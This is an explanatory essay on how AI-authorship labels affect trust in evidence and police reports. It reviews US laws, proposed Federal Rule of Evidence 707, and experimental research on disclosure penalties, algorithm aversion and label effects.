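# Do Labels Disclosing AI Authorship Raise or Lower Trust in Adjudication?

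## What an AI label tells a fact-finder, and what well-placed trust means

A fact-finder is the person or body that decides what happened in a court case or arbitration, often a jury but sometimes a judge sitting alone, a lay judge or an arbitrator. Fact-finders have long worked with machine output such as breath-alcohol readings, but more of the material they see has now passed through artificial intelligence. Software compares a face on a security video with a database of photographs, cleans up a muffled recording, or writes the first draft of a police report from an officer's body-camera audio.

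An AI label is any statement to the reader that AI made, drafted or altered an item. Lawmakers who ask for such labels generally assume that people who know about the AI will weigh the item with more care. But readers might instead distrust every labeled item, good or bad, or take "AI" as a mark of precision and trust the item more.

Machine-generated evidence is the output of a computer system that a party offers in a case to prove a fact. The phrase is so broad that the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal advocacy group, objected that, taken literally, it covers a computer printout. The category overlaps only partly with material that carries AI labels. A breath-test reading is machine-generated but may involve no AI, while an AI-drafted police report becomes the officer's own account once the officer signs it.

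### Four things a label can convey

Suppose a party offers a recording of a phone call that a technician has run through AI software to bring out a faint voice. A minimal label would disclose only that someone used AI on the recording. A fuller one would explain what the software did. It matters a good deal whether the software lowered the traffic noise or filled in missing syllables. In a 2025 guide that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) excerpted in its meeting papers, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney note that lawyers have long used ordinary audio software to remove stray sounds. They argue that generative AI becomes misleading to the extent that it adds data absent from the original.

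A label can also warn that the words on the recording may be wrong. It can give an error rate, which is how often the software gets the words wrong on test recordings whose true content the testers know.

Jurors who learn only that someone used AI have to rely on what they already believe about AI, so one may well trust the evidence more and another less. Jurors who get a warning know to trust it less, but not how much less. An error rate helps with that, but only for the software in general. A juror who learns that the software garbles 4 recordings in 100 still does not know whether it garbled the one in evidence. An account of the AI's role is probably the most useful for finding a fault in a particular item, because it shows where to look.

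Lawyers usually do the checking that an AI label prompts. A defence lawyer who sees the label can ask for the untouched recording, demand the software's logs or hire an expert. Jurors can do none of this, so they can only believe the item more or less than they otherwise would. A bare notice that someone used AI may therefore be a useful prompt for a lawyer but a poor guide for a juror.

### Police reports in Utah and California

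Two US states have passed laws requiring AI labels on police reports, and Utah was the first. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, requires a disclaimer on any police report that AI wrote wholly or partly. The report's author must also certify having read it and reviewed it for accuracy. The bill's sponsor, state senator and former prosecutor Stephanie Pitcher, knew that several Utah agencies were already using Draft One, which drafts reports from body-camera recordings and is made by the police-technology company Axon, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more*.

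California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires each AI-assisted police report to name every AI program involved and prominently display the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, together with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage, if any, it worked from.

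The California sentence is a vague notice that someone used AI. It applies equally to a report that the officer rewrote line by line and one that the officer signed without changes. The first draft and the audit trail would show which happened, but they are in the agency's files. Neither state requires a warning or an error rate. If anything, the signature is reassuring, because the officer vouches for every fact in the report on the same page that carries the AI notice. A reader could reasonably finish that page with more or less confidence than before.

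A reader also can't infer much from a missing label. California's definition covers only systems that draft a narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictated report, and the law firm Aleshire & Wynder notes in *SB 524* that the duty does not extend to every use of AI. Under the statute's wording, an officer who types notes into a general chatbot seems to be exempt. Elsewhere the notice is optional. The law professor Ferguson reports in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that departments in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, switched off the software's default disclaimers. Some officers pasted the AI's narrative into reports they presented as their own, leaving no disclaimer and no record of the AI's role. A substitute version of another Utah bill, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*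 (2026), would require agencies to publish which safeguards they leave on. One listed safeguard inserts obvious errors into the draft, presumably to catch officers who sign without reading.

Most readers of these reports are not jurors, so studies of jurors cover only a small part of the readership. According to Ferguson, plea bargains resolve more than 95% of cases in the US criminal system, and in many lower-level cases the police report is the basis for charging, detention before trial, motions, the plea, sentencing and the revocation of probation. The prosecutor who reads the report is not strictly a fact-finder, but if the defendant pleads guilty, nobody else may ever test its version of events.

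### Proposed Rule 707

U.S. federal rulemakers have been working on a different tool, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. It builds on Rule 702, which requires a party offering expert testimony to satisfy the judge that the testimony will help the fact-finder, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The published draft would extend those four requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same content would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. The draft exempts the output of "simple scientific instruments".

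The purpose is to close a loophole. Writing for the committee in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) explains that Rule 702 plainly applies when an expert relies on AI, but does not clearly apply when a party submits the output directly or through a lay witness who merely "pressed the button". The hearsay rules are little help because they rely on cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. The committee's reporter, who drafts its memoranda, illustrated the danger with a civil suit over a face-recognition match. The match came from a database mostly of people of colour who had received traffic tickets, and the officers who ran the search had no training in the software.

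Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* dates the decision to publish the rule to 10 June 2025 and the public comment period to 15 August 2025 through 16 February 2026. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the Justice Department wrote that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already cover AI evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

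On 7 May 2026 the committee declined to move the rule forward. It preferred a redraft but did not send that version out for comment. The redraft uses the term "artificial intelligence", ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, allows other proof in exceptional circumstances, and requires notice to the other side. In June the Standing Committee, the committee's parent body, also left the matter for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

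The committee next scheduled a symposium of technologists and litigators for October 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) gives the date as 15 October. The project may still end without a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" it amid disagreement over the burden on litigators and even over how to define AI.

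Had Rule 707 taken effect, it would not have required labels, because it governs only whether the judge admits the evidence. John Siffert, a lawyer on the committee, and two co-authors pointed out in an article reprinted by the Advisory Committee that the rule's text does not address what happens at trial after machine output is admitted. A jury might receive the output with no witness, or with a technician who cannot explain the machine's reasoning, and they worried that this would distort how much weight jurors give it. The committee left the matter to the judge, and its accompanying note suggested instructing jurors that machine output is subject to error. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, asked the symposium to address the same gap.

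The committee's working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), is also addressed to the judge. A party who alleges that AI fabricated an item would first have to produce evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding this draft in reserve. In a Federal Judicial Center survey of federal judges, only fifteen respondents reported having dealt with a deepfake issue. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reports that the survey covered nearly 1,000 judges.

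### How much an item of evidence should move a reader

To judge whether a label improves matters, one needs some idea of how far an item ought to move the fact-finder in the first place. The usual yardstick is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. It combines with what the fact-finder believed beforehand through a simple multiplication:

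odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that in tests, a face-comparison program reports a match for 90 of every 100 pairs of photographs that show the same person, and for 1 of every 100 pairs that show different people. Its likelihood ratio for a match is 90 divided by 1, or 90. If a juror, based on the other evidence, puts the odds that the man on the video is the defendant at 1 to 30, the probability is about 3%. A match raises the odds to 90 to 30, or 3 to 1, and the probability to 75%.

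Suppose a second program reports a match for 99 of 100 same-person pairs and for 10 of 100 different-person pairs. Each program makes 11 mistakes in those 200 tests, so a label could truthfully describe both as 94.5% accurate. But the second program's likelihood ratio is only 9.9, and the same juror should end at a probability of about 25%. A single accuracy figure on a label can therefore mislead. A reader needs the rates of both false matches and misses, which a notice that someone used AI does not provide.

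### Level, discrimination and calibration

Studies of trust often measure its level, meaning how much people believe an item on average, with and without a label. Discrimination is the difference between how often a person accepts accurate items and how often they accept faulty ones. A label can change the level of trust without changing discrimination, or the reverse.

The figures below are invented to illustrate this. Readers accept or reject each of many AI outputs. The last two columns give the share of correct decisions (accepting an accurate output or rejecting a faulty one) when 80% of the outputs are accurate and when only 20% are.

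| | Accept accurate outputs | Accept faulty outputs | Gap | Correct, 80% accurate | Correct, 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 72% | 48% |
| Label A | 65% | 45% | 20 points | 63% | 57% |
| Label B | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 62% | 38% |
| Label C | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 78% | 72% |

The 72% can be worked out from 100 outputs, 80 of them accurate. Without a label, readers accept 80% of the accurate outputs, which makes 64 correct decisions, and reject 40% of the 20 faulty ones, which makes 8 more.

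Label A makes readers trust all outputs 15 points less without making them better at telling good from bad. Whether that helps depends on how many of the outputs are accurate. If most are accurate, most of the extra items readers reject are good, and correct decisions fall from 72% to 63%. If most are faulty, the label raises correct decisions from 48% to 57%. It has no net effect on correct decisions when half the outputs are accurate.

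An experiment that measured only average trust could not distinguish label B from label C. When 80% of outputs are accurate, readers accept 70% of all outputs under either label, down from 76% with no label. But they judge 78% of outputs correctly under label C and 62% under label B.

Counting correct decisions is also a flawed measure, because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If 80% of outputs are accurate, a reader who accepted everything would be right 80% of the time, more often than readers under label C. But that reader would believe all 20 faulty outputs in every 100, while readers under label C believe 6. If one of the faulty outputs is a false match that sends somebody to prison, most people would prefer label C, even though readers under it also reject 16 sound outputs.

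Calibration is how closely trust follows accuracy. With no label, the readers in the table accept 76% of outputs from a system that is right 80% of the time and 64% of outputs from one that is right 20% of the time. Their trust is badly calibrated, because acceptance differs by only 12 points while accuracy differs by 60. Giving readers an accurate error rate for each system could in principle fix this, since they would learn to rely on the first system and doubt the second. This could happen without any gain in discrimination, the ability to tell which of a single system's outputs are wrong.

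To judge an AI label's effect, we need to know whether it raises or lowers trust, in which items, and how many of the items that reach the reader are sound. That proportion depends on earlier screening. If judges screen machine-generated evidence as strictly as the drafters of Rule 707 wanted, most of what a jury sees should be accurate, and a label that only spreads doubt will do harm. No judge screens a police report before the prosecutor reads it. This doesn't imply that most AI-drafted reports are faulty, but nobody has filtered out the ones that are.

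### The mock-juror experiment

Researchers study jury decisions with mock jurors, who read or watch a case and decide it as a juror would, because they rarely get to study real deliberations and cannot give real juries different versions of the same trial. Typically a team recruits several hundred adults who would qualify for jury service, often through an online panel. Each participant reads a summary of an invented case and the judge's instructions on the burden of proof. A computer randomly assigns participants to versions that differ in one detail, such as whether the summary mentions AI. Participants then give a verdict, estimate the probability of guilt from 0 to 100, and rate the evidence. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups beyond ordinary random variation is the effect of that detail.

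Vignette experiments are good for establishing cause, but they differ from real trials in obvious ways. A written vignette condenses days of testimony into a few minutes of reading. One line about AI in a short summary may stand out far more than it would in a courtroom, or a hurried participant may skip it. There is usually no live cross-examination, in which a lawyer would normally explain what the AI did and how it could fail. Online participants have not gone through jury selection, are paid whatever they decide, and cannot send anyone to prison.

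Most of these studies also leave out deliberation. A jury might correct one member's misunderstanding of an error rate, or one confident sceptic might persuade the others to reject sound evidence. Averages of individual answers cannot show which is more common. Applying mock-juror results to prosecutors and judges would be equally risky, because they read such material every week and may stop noticing a standard label.

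An experiment that varies the label but not the evidence can measure only the level of trust. Measuring discrimination takes at least four groups, because both accurate and faulty evidence must be shown with and without the label. The result is a difference between two differences, and detecting it takes roughly four times as many participants as detecting a simple effect of the same size. An invented case has no true answer to check, so researchers also have to decide what counts as faulty, and they usually have to write the fault in, for example as a poor-quality photograph or a high error rate. Studies of news and social media can use real items known to be true or false, which helps explain why so much of the evidence about labels comes from people reading headlines and so little from people deciding cases.

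## Why a label saying AI was used often lowers trust

Jurors who learn from a label that AI drafted a police report might think less of the officer for leaving the writing to a machine, doubt that the report is accurate, or become less willing to convict. A juror can have one of these reactions without the others, for example by thinking the officer is lazy but still believing the report.

In experiments, people fairly reliably place somewhat less trust in someone who admits to using AI. They often also think the text is slightly less accurate, but the disclosure may not change how much the text persuades them. Almost all of this evidence comes from readers, consumers, students and workers, including some legal analysts, rather than from mock jurors.

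### What readers infer

A label lowers trust only if readers notice it and draw a conclusion from it. Readers may miss a notice in small type at the foot of a page, which is presumably why California requires a prominent one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a source label as supplying a category and not evidence about the item, so readers base their conclusions on their existing beliefs about AI.

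The same paper describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles, attributed either to AI or to a person. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. That makes sense if readers use the label to compare hosts. When every host uses AI, the label doesn't single anyone out, but in a mixture it marks the hosts who apparently didn't make the effort to write their own profiles. A prosecutor reading both labelled and unlabelled police reports also sees a mixture.

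Readers say much the same when researchers ask them. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) collected comments from people who learned how much of a text AI had written. In 103 responses, they complained of a lack of human effort or agency. Some said the author was outsourcing the responsibility to think. The complaints grew harsher as the AI's share rose. One participant, who saw a text labelled as 70% AI, concluded that the writer had barely proofread it.

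That last comment mixes up two inferences, that the writer was lazy and that the proofreading was poor. Laziness reflects badly on the writer's character but has little to do with whether the text is true. Poor proofreading makes errors more likely, so it is a sensible reason to doubt a police report. But the participant had no evidence of poor proofreading, only a percentage.

### The penalty for admitting to AI use

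*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, job applicants, designers, investment funds and others. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) puts the total number of participants above 5,000. It reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, that investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and that clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. The effect also appeared among legal analysts, the participants closest to a courtroom, according to *I Use AI at Work*, a summary that Schilke and Reimann wrote for the business school EGADE.

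Algorithm aversion, which means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine, can be at most part of the explanation. Glessmer (2025), who blogs about oceanography and university teaching, quotes Schilke and Reimann as saying that people trust a person who discloses AI use even less than an AI doing the same job alone. This would be strange if participants were worried only about errors, since a person working with AI should catch at least some of its mistakes.

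Schilke and Reimann explain the lower trust in terms of legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. People expect a professor to read the essays. A professor who gives them to a machine breaks that expectation, while a grading program does what people expect of it.

Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), tried to break legitimacy into steps. The researchers first asked 130 people to imagine a human resources manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. The 76 who had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate said that it was unusual, that the manager was taking the easy route, and that it was insincere. The other 54 did not continue, so the explanations come only from people who already objected.

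In a follow-up experiment, 94 new participants imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter from its managing director dismissing a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, and the other half saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The data fit a sequence in which AI use first strikes people as atypical, then makes the director seem less committed and less authentic, and finally lowers trust. But the researchers measured those perceptions without manipulating them separately, and they acknowledge that the experiment can't establish the order. People also particularly want a human touch in a dismissal letter, and they may not want one as much in a log of seized property.

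If the trust penalty starts with AI use seeming atypical, it should shrink as AI becomes a normal part of a job. The evidence on this is mixed. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller penalty among people who like technology or think AI is accurate, but not among people who were familiar with AI or used it often. Perhaps the penalty depends on whether people think AI belongs in that particular job, not on whether they use it themselves.

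### Voluntary labels, mandatory labels and getting caught

Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Softer wording didn't remove the penalty, even when the disclosure said that a human had reviewed the AI's output. On this evidence, police officers in California would still lose some trust, although their reports combine a mandatory notice with a signed statement that the officer reviewed the contents.

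An officer who doesn't disclose AI use avoids a smaller loss of trust but risks a larger one, because trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the person disclosed it. Officers in Indiana and Colorado who pasted AI narratives into reports with no disclaimer face this risk. If a defence lawyer brings out the AI use in cross-examination, the jury hears about it from the officer's opponent instead of the officer.

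Leaving off the label is a better gamble when discovery is less likely. Schilke and Reimann recommend that organisations that require disclosure enforce the rule, and they suggest AI detectors, which Glessmer calls questionable. California's rules give lawyers better evidence, because police agencies must keep the AI's first draft and an audit trail. An officer who knows that these records exist has a good reason to label the report.

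Like most vignettes, these short scenarios make the use of AI stand out. Jurors who have watched an officer testify for an hour know much more about the officer, so the label may affect their trust less. But a hostile cross-examination can keep returning to the AI for most of that hour.

### A negative average with a very wide spread

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of research on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants in total. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans, with a Cohen's d of −0.21. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that about 58% of people dealing with a human will respond more favourably than the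 average person dealing with AI. If there were no difference, the figure would be 50%.

The meta-analysis mainly measures how people react to AI doing a job, which is close to, but not the same as, how they react to a label disclosing that AI was used. Its "AI labels" are the names researchers gave the machine, such as algorithm, assistant or robot, and in about 80% of the results the AI had extensive autonomy.

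The average effect is clearly negative, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.29 to −0.14. The 95% prediction interval, which covers the effect one should expect in a new setting, runs from about −1.20 to 0.78. Hundreds of results can give a quite precise estimate of the average reaction to AI, while the reaction in any one setting remains hard to predict.

An AI label could lower or raise trust in a new setting, because true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.5, more than twice the size of the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, people would respond less favourably to AI in about two new settings out of three and more favourably in the rest. Little of the variation between results seems to come from chance. I-squared, which estimates the share that reflects real differences rather than the luck of who took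 part, is about 96%. A lawmaker who reads only the average would expect an AI label to make jurors a little more sceptical, but the prediction interval includes both jurors becoming far more sceptical and jurors trusting the evidence more.

Some of the variation is related to the setting and to how much autonomy the AI had. The 28 results from legal and public-safety settings averaged −0.45, about twice the overall figure. Results in which the AI had only limited autonomy averaged −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. An AI-drafted report that an officer edits falls into both groups, so the meta-analysis gives no clear prediction for it. In a preregistered experiment by Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, the 547 participants marked down messages that AI only helped write as well as those it wrote entirely.

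The average effect also shrank, from −0.42 in research from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 from 2020 onward. For judgements of competence and performance, the kind most relevant to evidence, it was 0.02 in the later period, essentially zero. This trend fits the idea that the penalty fades as AI becomes ordinary, although later researchers also studied different machines and tasks. The analysis covers articles from 2002 to 2023, so it misses most of the research on ChatGPT and its successors.

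### The same answer under two labels

To isolate a label's effect on credibility, *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) put different labels on the same answers to health questions. Human professionals wrote some of the answers and an AI model wrote the others, but any answer could be labelled "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated", regardless of who wrote it. Forty people without medical backgrounds each read 12 questions with their answers and rated their trust on a five-point scale, while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. Nobody saw the same answer under both labels.

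Trust averaged 3.80 for answers labeled as human and 3.67 for answers labeled as AI. The true source had a larger effect in the opposite direction, with the AI's answers averaging 3.85 and the professionals' answers 3.62. So participants preferred the AI's writing but rated it lower when it was labeled as AI. AI answers falsely labeled as human were trusted most, at 3.92.

Eye-tracking showed that participants had more fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on the label when it said human, and more on the answer itself when the label said AI. Sun and colleagues interpret the extra attention to the answer as closer scrutiny, which is what supporters of AI labels hope for. Readers may also look longer at a text because they are unsure what to make of it. The experiment did not test whether the extra looking helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

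Sun and colleagues then gave the same task to eight language models. Developers often use such models as automated "judges" that score text. All eight gave higher trust scores to answers with the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. In the models whose internal workings the researchers could examine, the AI label was also associated with greater uncertainty about which score to give.

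The most likely explanation is that the models learned the preference from human writing and human feedback, though the experiment doesn't prove this. A law firm that has a model rank documents by reliability should probably remove the AI labels first. Otherwise the ranking will partly reflect the labels, and a reviewer who sees both may count the same doubt twice.

### When the label doesn't change minds

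Lower credibility should make a text less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, read an AI-written message in favour of it, and rated it again. The four policies were obscure and few people have firm views on them; they included paying college athletes and importing drugs. The same message was labelled as written by an expert AI model, labelled as written by a human policy expert, or left unlabelled.

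The messages moved people's support by 9.74 points on average, and 92.0% of the participants who saw an author label believed it. But the labels made no significant difference to how far people moved. Participants with the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that range, the label would have cancelled less than a fifth of the messages' effect. Ratings of the messages' accuracy and people's willingness to share them didn't differ significantly either.

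Participants with the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who thought a human expert had written the message. When the researchers dropped people who disbelieved their label, the gap grew to 1.82 points, just short of significance. Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human one. The AI label also described its source as an "expert" model trained in US policy, a flattering description that a police report in California will not give its software.

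Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, had a random sample of 3,861 British adults read a news article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but had no significant effect on support for it.

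This looks like a second, weaker demonstration that credibility can fall without persuasion falling too. Everyone in the study read the article, and Wang and colleagues asked about support only afterwards, so they could not tell whether the article changed anyone's mind. If it changed nobody's, no label could have made it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by asking both before and after people read.

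Half of the British participants read a short, neutral introduction to generative AI before the article. For them, the label's effect on accuracy was roughly a tenth of a point, compared with roughly a quarter of a point for the others. The researchers suggest that the introduction made AI seem normal, which fits the typicality account.

Labels sometimes reduce persuasion. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of medical research, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made messages correcting health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. The review also covers an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations weakened belief in the theories, especially when participants thought they were talking to a human.

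### Which kind of trust matters for a verdict

A verdict depends on the weight of the evidence, meaning how far it moves the fact-finder towards one side. Credibility and trust in the discloser matter only if they change that weight. Of the experiments here, the one by Gallegos and colleagues comes closest to measuring weight, and it found that labels had no effect on persuasion.

I don't think that result carries over to most evidence, because it concerns arguments. A reader can assess an argument for paying college athletes without trusting whoever wrote it. A juror can do the same with a lawyer's closing speech, so labeling the speech as AI-drafted might well change nothing. But if an officer reports that the suspect admitted taking a bag, and there is no recording, jurors have to rely on the officer, so they will give the evidence less weight if they trust the officer less.

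An example with invented numbers shows how much a label can weaken a report as evidence. Suppose a juror thinks an officer would report an admission in 90 of 100 cases where the suspect made one, and in 3 of 100 where the suspect did not. The likelihood ratio is 30. If the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect made the admission at 1 to 5, the report raises them to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. If the juror then learns that AI drafted the report, suspects that the officer only skimmed it, and raises the estimate of false reports from 3 to 9 in 100, the likelihood ratio drops to 10. The odds are then 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

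The juror in this example still thinks the officer would avoid a false report 91 times in 100, down from 97. That drop might be a fraction of a point on a five-point credibility scale, like the effects that Wang and Sun and their colleagues measured, but it could turn a conviction into an acquittal if the case rests on the admission. If the jury hears the suspect's words on the body camera recording, the label on the written report should hardly matter.

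## When a label saying AI was used raises trust

A label that lawmakers meant as a caution could also raise a juror's trust in a police report drafted by AI. The juror could reason that software has no grudge against the suspect and no arrest to justify. If the software wrote the report from body-camera audio, the juror may take it for something close to a transcript and trust it more than an officer's own account.

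In 2008, the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described a mental shortcut that researchers now call the machine heuristic. People who see that a machine produced some information assume that it is objective, accurate and unbiased. This is sometimes reasonable, since a breath-testing device has no bias for or against the person being tested. But impartial software can still be inaccurate, as when a program transcribes one word in ten incorrectly. With a police report, the officer also edits the software's draft and can reintroduce bias.

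### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it comes from a machine and not a person. It is the opposite of algorithm aversion.

Much of the research on aversion to algorithms goes back to experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. Participants could bet a bonus on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human, for instance about how well business students would do. Those who had first seen the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They apparently forgave a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

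Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite. Their participants estimated numbers, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice. They revised their estimates further towards the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, so judges may not react as jurors do.

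These results can be reconciled because Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after seeing it make mistakes, while Logg's knew only that an algorithm was involved. A juror who reads an AI label is usually in the same position as Logg's participants, at least until a cross-examiner points out the AI's errors.

The type of task matters too. A meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Predicting sales is a typical example. If either condition fails, people prefer the human, as co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI*. According to MIT Sloan, the analysis covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, and coders rated each task on the two conditions.

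In a trial, this would predict appreciation for software that measures a car's speed from video and aversion to software that judges whether a defendant feels remorse. An AI-drafted police report falls somewhere in between, because readers may think a machine is good at writing down what people said but expect the officer to decide which events mattered.

The meta-analysis is less helpful about labels than its size suggests. It concerns choices between AI and a person, but jurors who hear about a face-recognition match already know that a computer made it. Adding the word "AI" only changes what kind of machine they think it was, and AI could seem either more impressive or more suspect than an ordinary computer. Also, the coders rated how capable AI seems in general, and an individual juror may see it differently.

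### A label that helped false posts

The most striking case of a label raising trust comes from an online experiment in China in spring 2024. In it, 433 people read eight short posts in the style of Sina Weibo, a social network similar to X. Four posts were accurate, and four repeated rumours about food safety or disease prevention that an official fact-checking site had debunked. GPT-4 wrote all eight, so an AI label would have been true of any of them.

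The survey software decided at random whether to show this label in red above each post's text: "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". The researchers removed usernames, likes and comments, and participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

The researchers expected the label to make false posts less credible and true posts more credible, but it did the reverse. The table shows average credibility, in rating points, as estimated by their statistical model. The average for true posts with a label is set at zero, and the other values are relative to it.

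| | No label | AI label | Change with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | +0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 | +0.71 |
| True minus false | 0.84 | −0.09 | |

Without labels, participants rated true posts 0.84 points above false ones. With labels, they no longer distinguished between the two. False posts scored slightly higher, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

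Average ratings don't show this pattern. Across equal numbers of true and false posts, the label raised credibility by about a quarter of a point, which looks like a mild credential effect. If about 77% of the posts had been true, the gains for false posts and the losses for true ones would have cancelled out, and the label would have seemed to have no effect.

The researchers explain the result as a two-stage process. The label first triggers the machine heuristic, so readers scrutinise the post less and accept more false claims. Readers who are motivated to think further then consider how well the post explains its subject. At this stage, the stereotype of AI as competent but cold makes true posts less credible to them.

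If readers think machines are objective, the label should help true posts as well, and this explanation does not make clear why the second stage should hurt true posts more than false ones. The researchers did not ask participants whether they considered AI objective, so the claim that they used this heuristic is a guess.

The label may have made people less sure which posts were true. After a pretest, the researchers had kept only false posts with average ratings between 1.5 and 2.5 and true posts with average ratings above 3.5. Readers who become unsure about both kinds will move their ratings towards the middle, so the false posts rise and the true ones fall. In that case, readers don't treat the label as a credential, but it still does harm because they stop using what they know. The rise for false posts was over three times the fall for true ones, so if this is what happened, unsure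 readers still leaned towards belief.

The label made false posts more credible even to participants who disliked AI. For false food posts, it raised credibility by about 1.4 points among people with relatively mild objections to AI and by about 0.7 among those with strong ones. For false disease posts, attitudes to AI made no significant difference to the increase. People who disliked AI more also marked down labelled true posts more heavily, so their scepticism was mostly misdirected.

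The experiment had only four false posts, and the size of the effect varied with the topic. It also tested only one label, and the word "detected" in it suggests that somebody ran a check. Some readers may have assumed that the platform had examined the post and found nothing wrong except its authorship. A plain "written with AI" might work differently. Participants rated only credibility, so the experiment doesn't establish whether anyone came to believe the rumours. They were also mostly young and well educated.

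The result is also hard to apply to machine-generated evidence. Participants could recognise some of the health rumours as dubious from general knowledge, and the label interfered with that. A false face-recognition match looks exactly like a true one, so jurors have little ability to tell them apart that a label could weaken. The finding is more worrying for evidence that jurors can check against common sense, such as a transcript in which the software has wrongly attributed an implausible statement to a witness.

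### Chatbots, news and disclaimers

A second experiment from China found that the same kind of label can raise trust in one setting and lower it in another. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 60 pupils at a high school in Henan province to see no AI labels, simple labels or detailed ones. Each pupil looked at six chatbot replies to social media posts and six news posts illustrated with AI-generated images.

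Pupils trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to interact with it when the simple label, "AI social bots", followed its account name than when it had no label. A detailed label, which added that a large language model powered the replies, had no significant effect on trust or willingness to interact. The simple label on the news posts, "Image is AI-generated", lowered trust. A longer label that also asked readers to "carefully discern" made them less willing to share the posts.

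The contrast makes sense if trust means something different in each case. One of the bot's replies was a quip about how people value courage as they grow older. The quip makes no factual claim, so trusting the bot probably means finding it pleasant or honest about what it is. A news image is supposed to show something that happened, and so is a police report or an enhanced recording. The news image result, in which a label lowered trust, is therefore the part of this experiment closest to a courtroom.

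Only 54 questionnaires were usable, which left fewer than 20 pupils in a typical group. The researchers also tested many outcomes, so some of the significant results may be due to chance. The gain for chatbots is hard to reconcile with the theory that people want a human when a task is personal, since half of the bot's replies were to posts about people's emotions. Attitudes in China may partly explain the gain in Henan. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 87% of the Chinese public trusted AI, against 32% in the United States, where the same label could easily lower trust.

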